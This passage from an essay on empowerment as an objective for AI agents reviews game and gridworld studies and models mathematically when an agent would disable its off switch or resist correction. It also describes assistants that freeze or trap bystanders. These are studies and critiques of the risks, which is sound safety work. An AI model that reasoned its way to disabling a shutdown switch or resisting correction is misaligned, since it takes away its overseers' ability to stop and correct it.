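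*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) created an enemy by reversing the sign on the player's empowerment. In one scenario, the enemy pushed the player off a platform into lava, which drained the player's health, and then blocked the way back. When the enemy could also heal, it healed the player just before death, but never enough for the player to reach safety. It kept the player alive because it could still influence a living player. With less weight on its own empowerment, the enemy let the player die.

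The researchers had built in the hostility, so this does not show that empowerment alone makes agents cruel. But the enemy kept the player alive for the sake of its own control, as Ana would keep a captive ferryman alive for hers. The unequal pendulums are better evidence that egoistic empowerment can lead to domination, because one agent held the other down without any built-in hostility. Both game studies describe behaviour in a few hand-made scenarios and do not measure how often it occurs.

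*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes a similar combination for robots. In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani aim for similar results by having a robot preserve itself, protect its human partner and respond to the partner's actions, using empowerment as the measure for all three. The robot would not need to understand human language or conventions. The paper illustrates the idea with proof-of-principle scenarios.

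A robot that protects someone's empowerment will not treat confinement as the safest form of care, whereas a robot that minimised injuries might. This is an advantage over the coupled homeostatic drive. But the robot still needs a criterion for whose empowerment counts.

### The cost to bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025, examines what happens to people outside the objective. An assistant learns to help one person, the user, while a bystander pursues goals in the same small grid. The measure of harm is

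$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A),\qquad J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}_B(s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of an assistant that acts at random, and $\mathcal{E}_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The researchers estimated empowerment from how much the bystander's next move affected its position three steps later.

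Some of the tested assistants sought to empower the user, and others tried to help the user reach an inferred goal. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant seeks the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push boxes next to it** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push and pull boxes next to it** | 56% | 61% |
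| **Move any box from anywhere** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage with boxes. Others did harm by omission, leaving a bystander stuck in a corner that was of no use to the user. In the last row, assistants that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps at a time. The researchers suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants that sought the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

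The lower figures are hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to harm it would count as disempowering in about half of the layouts. The estimate also assumes that everyone else moves at random over the next three steps, so it may overlook an assistant that stands ready to block the bystander. The 96% figure is much clearer evidence of systematic harm. Its contrast with the 27% in the same row suggests that seeking broad control for someone can do less damage to others than pursuing that person's particular goal.

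The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 new layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that sought only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more.

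Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight each person should get, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no correct answer. They gave both people equal weight. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

### Would such an agent let people switch it off?

The most serious safety objection to the whole proposal is that an agent with a drive to persist and keep control has a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose it has $e$ bits of empowerment per step and people switch it off permanently with probability $q$ at each step. It could disable the switch, but this would take $k$ steps, during which it would have no other control and people could still switch it off. It gains by doing so if

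$$\frac{[\gamma(1-q)]^k}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

The number of bits cancels out. If $q$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent would not spend even one step disabling the switch. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it would spend up to 34. This is awkward for the care argument, because the patience that leads Ana to nurse the ferryman also makes an agent spend longer avoiding shutdown. An intermediate discount factor isn't a dependable solution either, because if $q$ rose to 10%, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would spend three steps disabling the switch.

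The agent need not resist every interruption. It could accept a temporary shutdown for repairs if it expected to have more control afterwards, which is the same reason a patient agent accepts sleep. Correction is harder to accept, because although a new policy doesn't change what the agent's body could do, an agent that adds up its empowerment over time would resist a policy that kept it in places with few options.

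Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and they are partly right. Leaving out a survival drive does not guarantee obedience, since the theorems about keeping options open suggest that agents with many other goals would also have reason to resist shutdown. But that reason disappears when a task is finished, whereas a drive for control has no end point. Even if agents with no stake are dangerous, agents with one may be too, and the reply leaves out other possibilities, such as agents with narrow, short tasks or agents whose objectives protect people's control.

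Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to be cautious about irreversible steps, but this caution offers people little protection. For the agent, the most irreversible event is its own permanent shutdown. Someone else's permanent loss, such as a bystander's death, matters to the agent only if it also limits the agent's own future options or if the agent's objective already includes that person.

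Shared priorities also do not ensure that vulnerable agents will accept correction, because agents that need the same things can become rivals. In one of the 2018 game scenarios, Guckelsberger and colleagues placed a single recharging tile on the platform. When the enemy's health was nearly gone, it took the tile, pushing the player off if necessary. The enemy was designed to be hostile, but two harmless agents that both needed the tile would have had the same conflict.

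Vulnerability is more reassuring when it makes an agent depend on people. A robot that only its owners can repair has a reason to keep them alive and willing to help, just as Ana does with her ferryman. This reason weakens if the robot can repair itself, find other helpers or force its owners to do the work. It is therefore weakest in very capable agents, for which safety matters most.

Giving weight to people's empowerment, as Salge and Polani suggest, could help because a working off switch gives people control. Suppose the switch gives a person 1 bit per step until they use it, again with $q$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 0.99. If a robot with 3 bits per step could disable the switch instantly, it would gain about 149 bits over time and the person would lose about 50. The robot would leave the switch alone only if the person's empowerment counted about three times as much as its own. In the dungeon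 game, the player's empowerment counted only two and a half times as much as the companion's, which would be too low here. A robot with 10 bits per step would need a ratio of about ten to one, so a weighting that was safe for a simple robot could fail as the robot became more capable.
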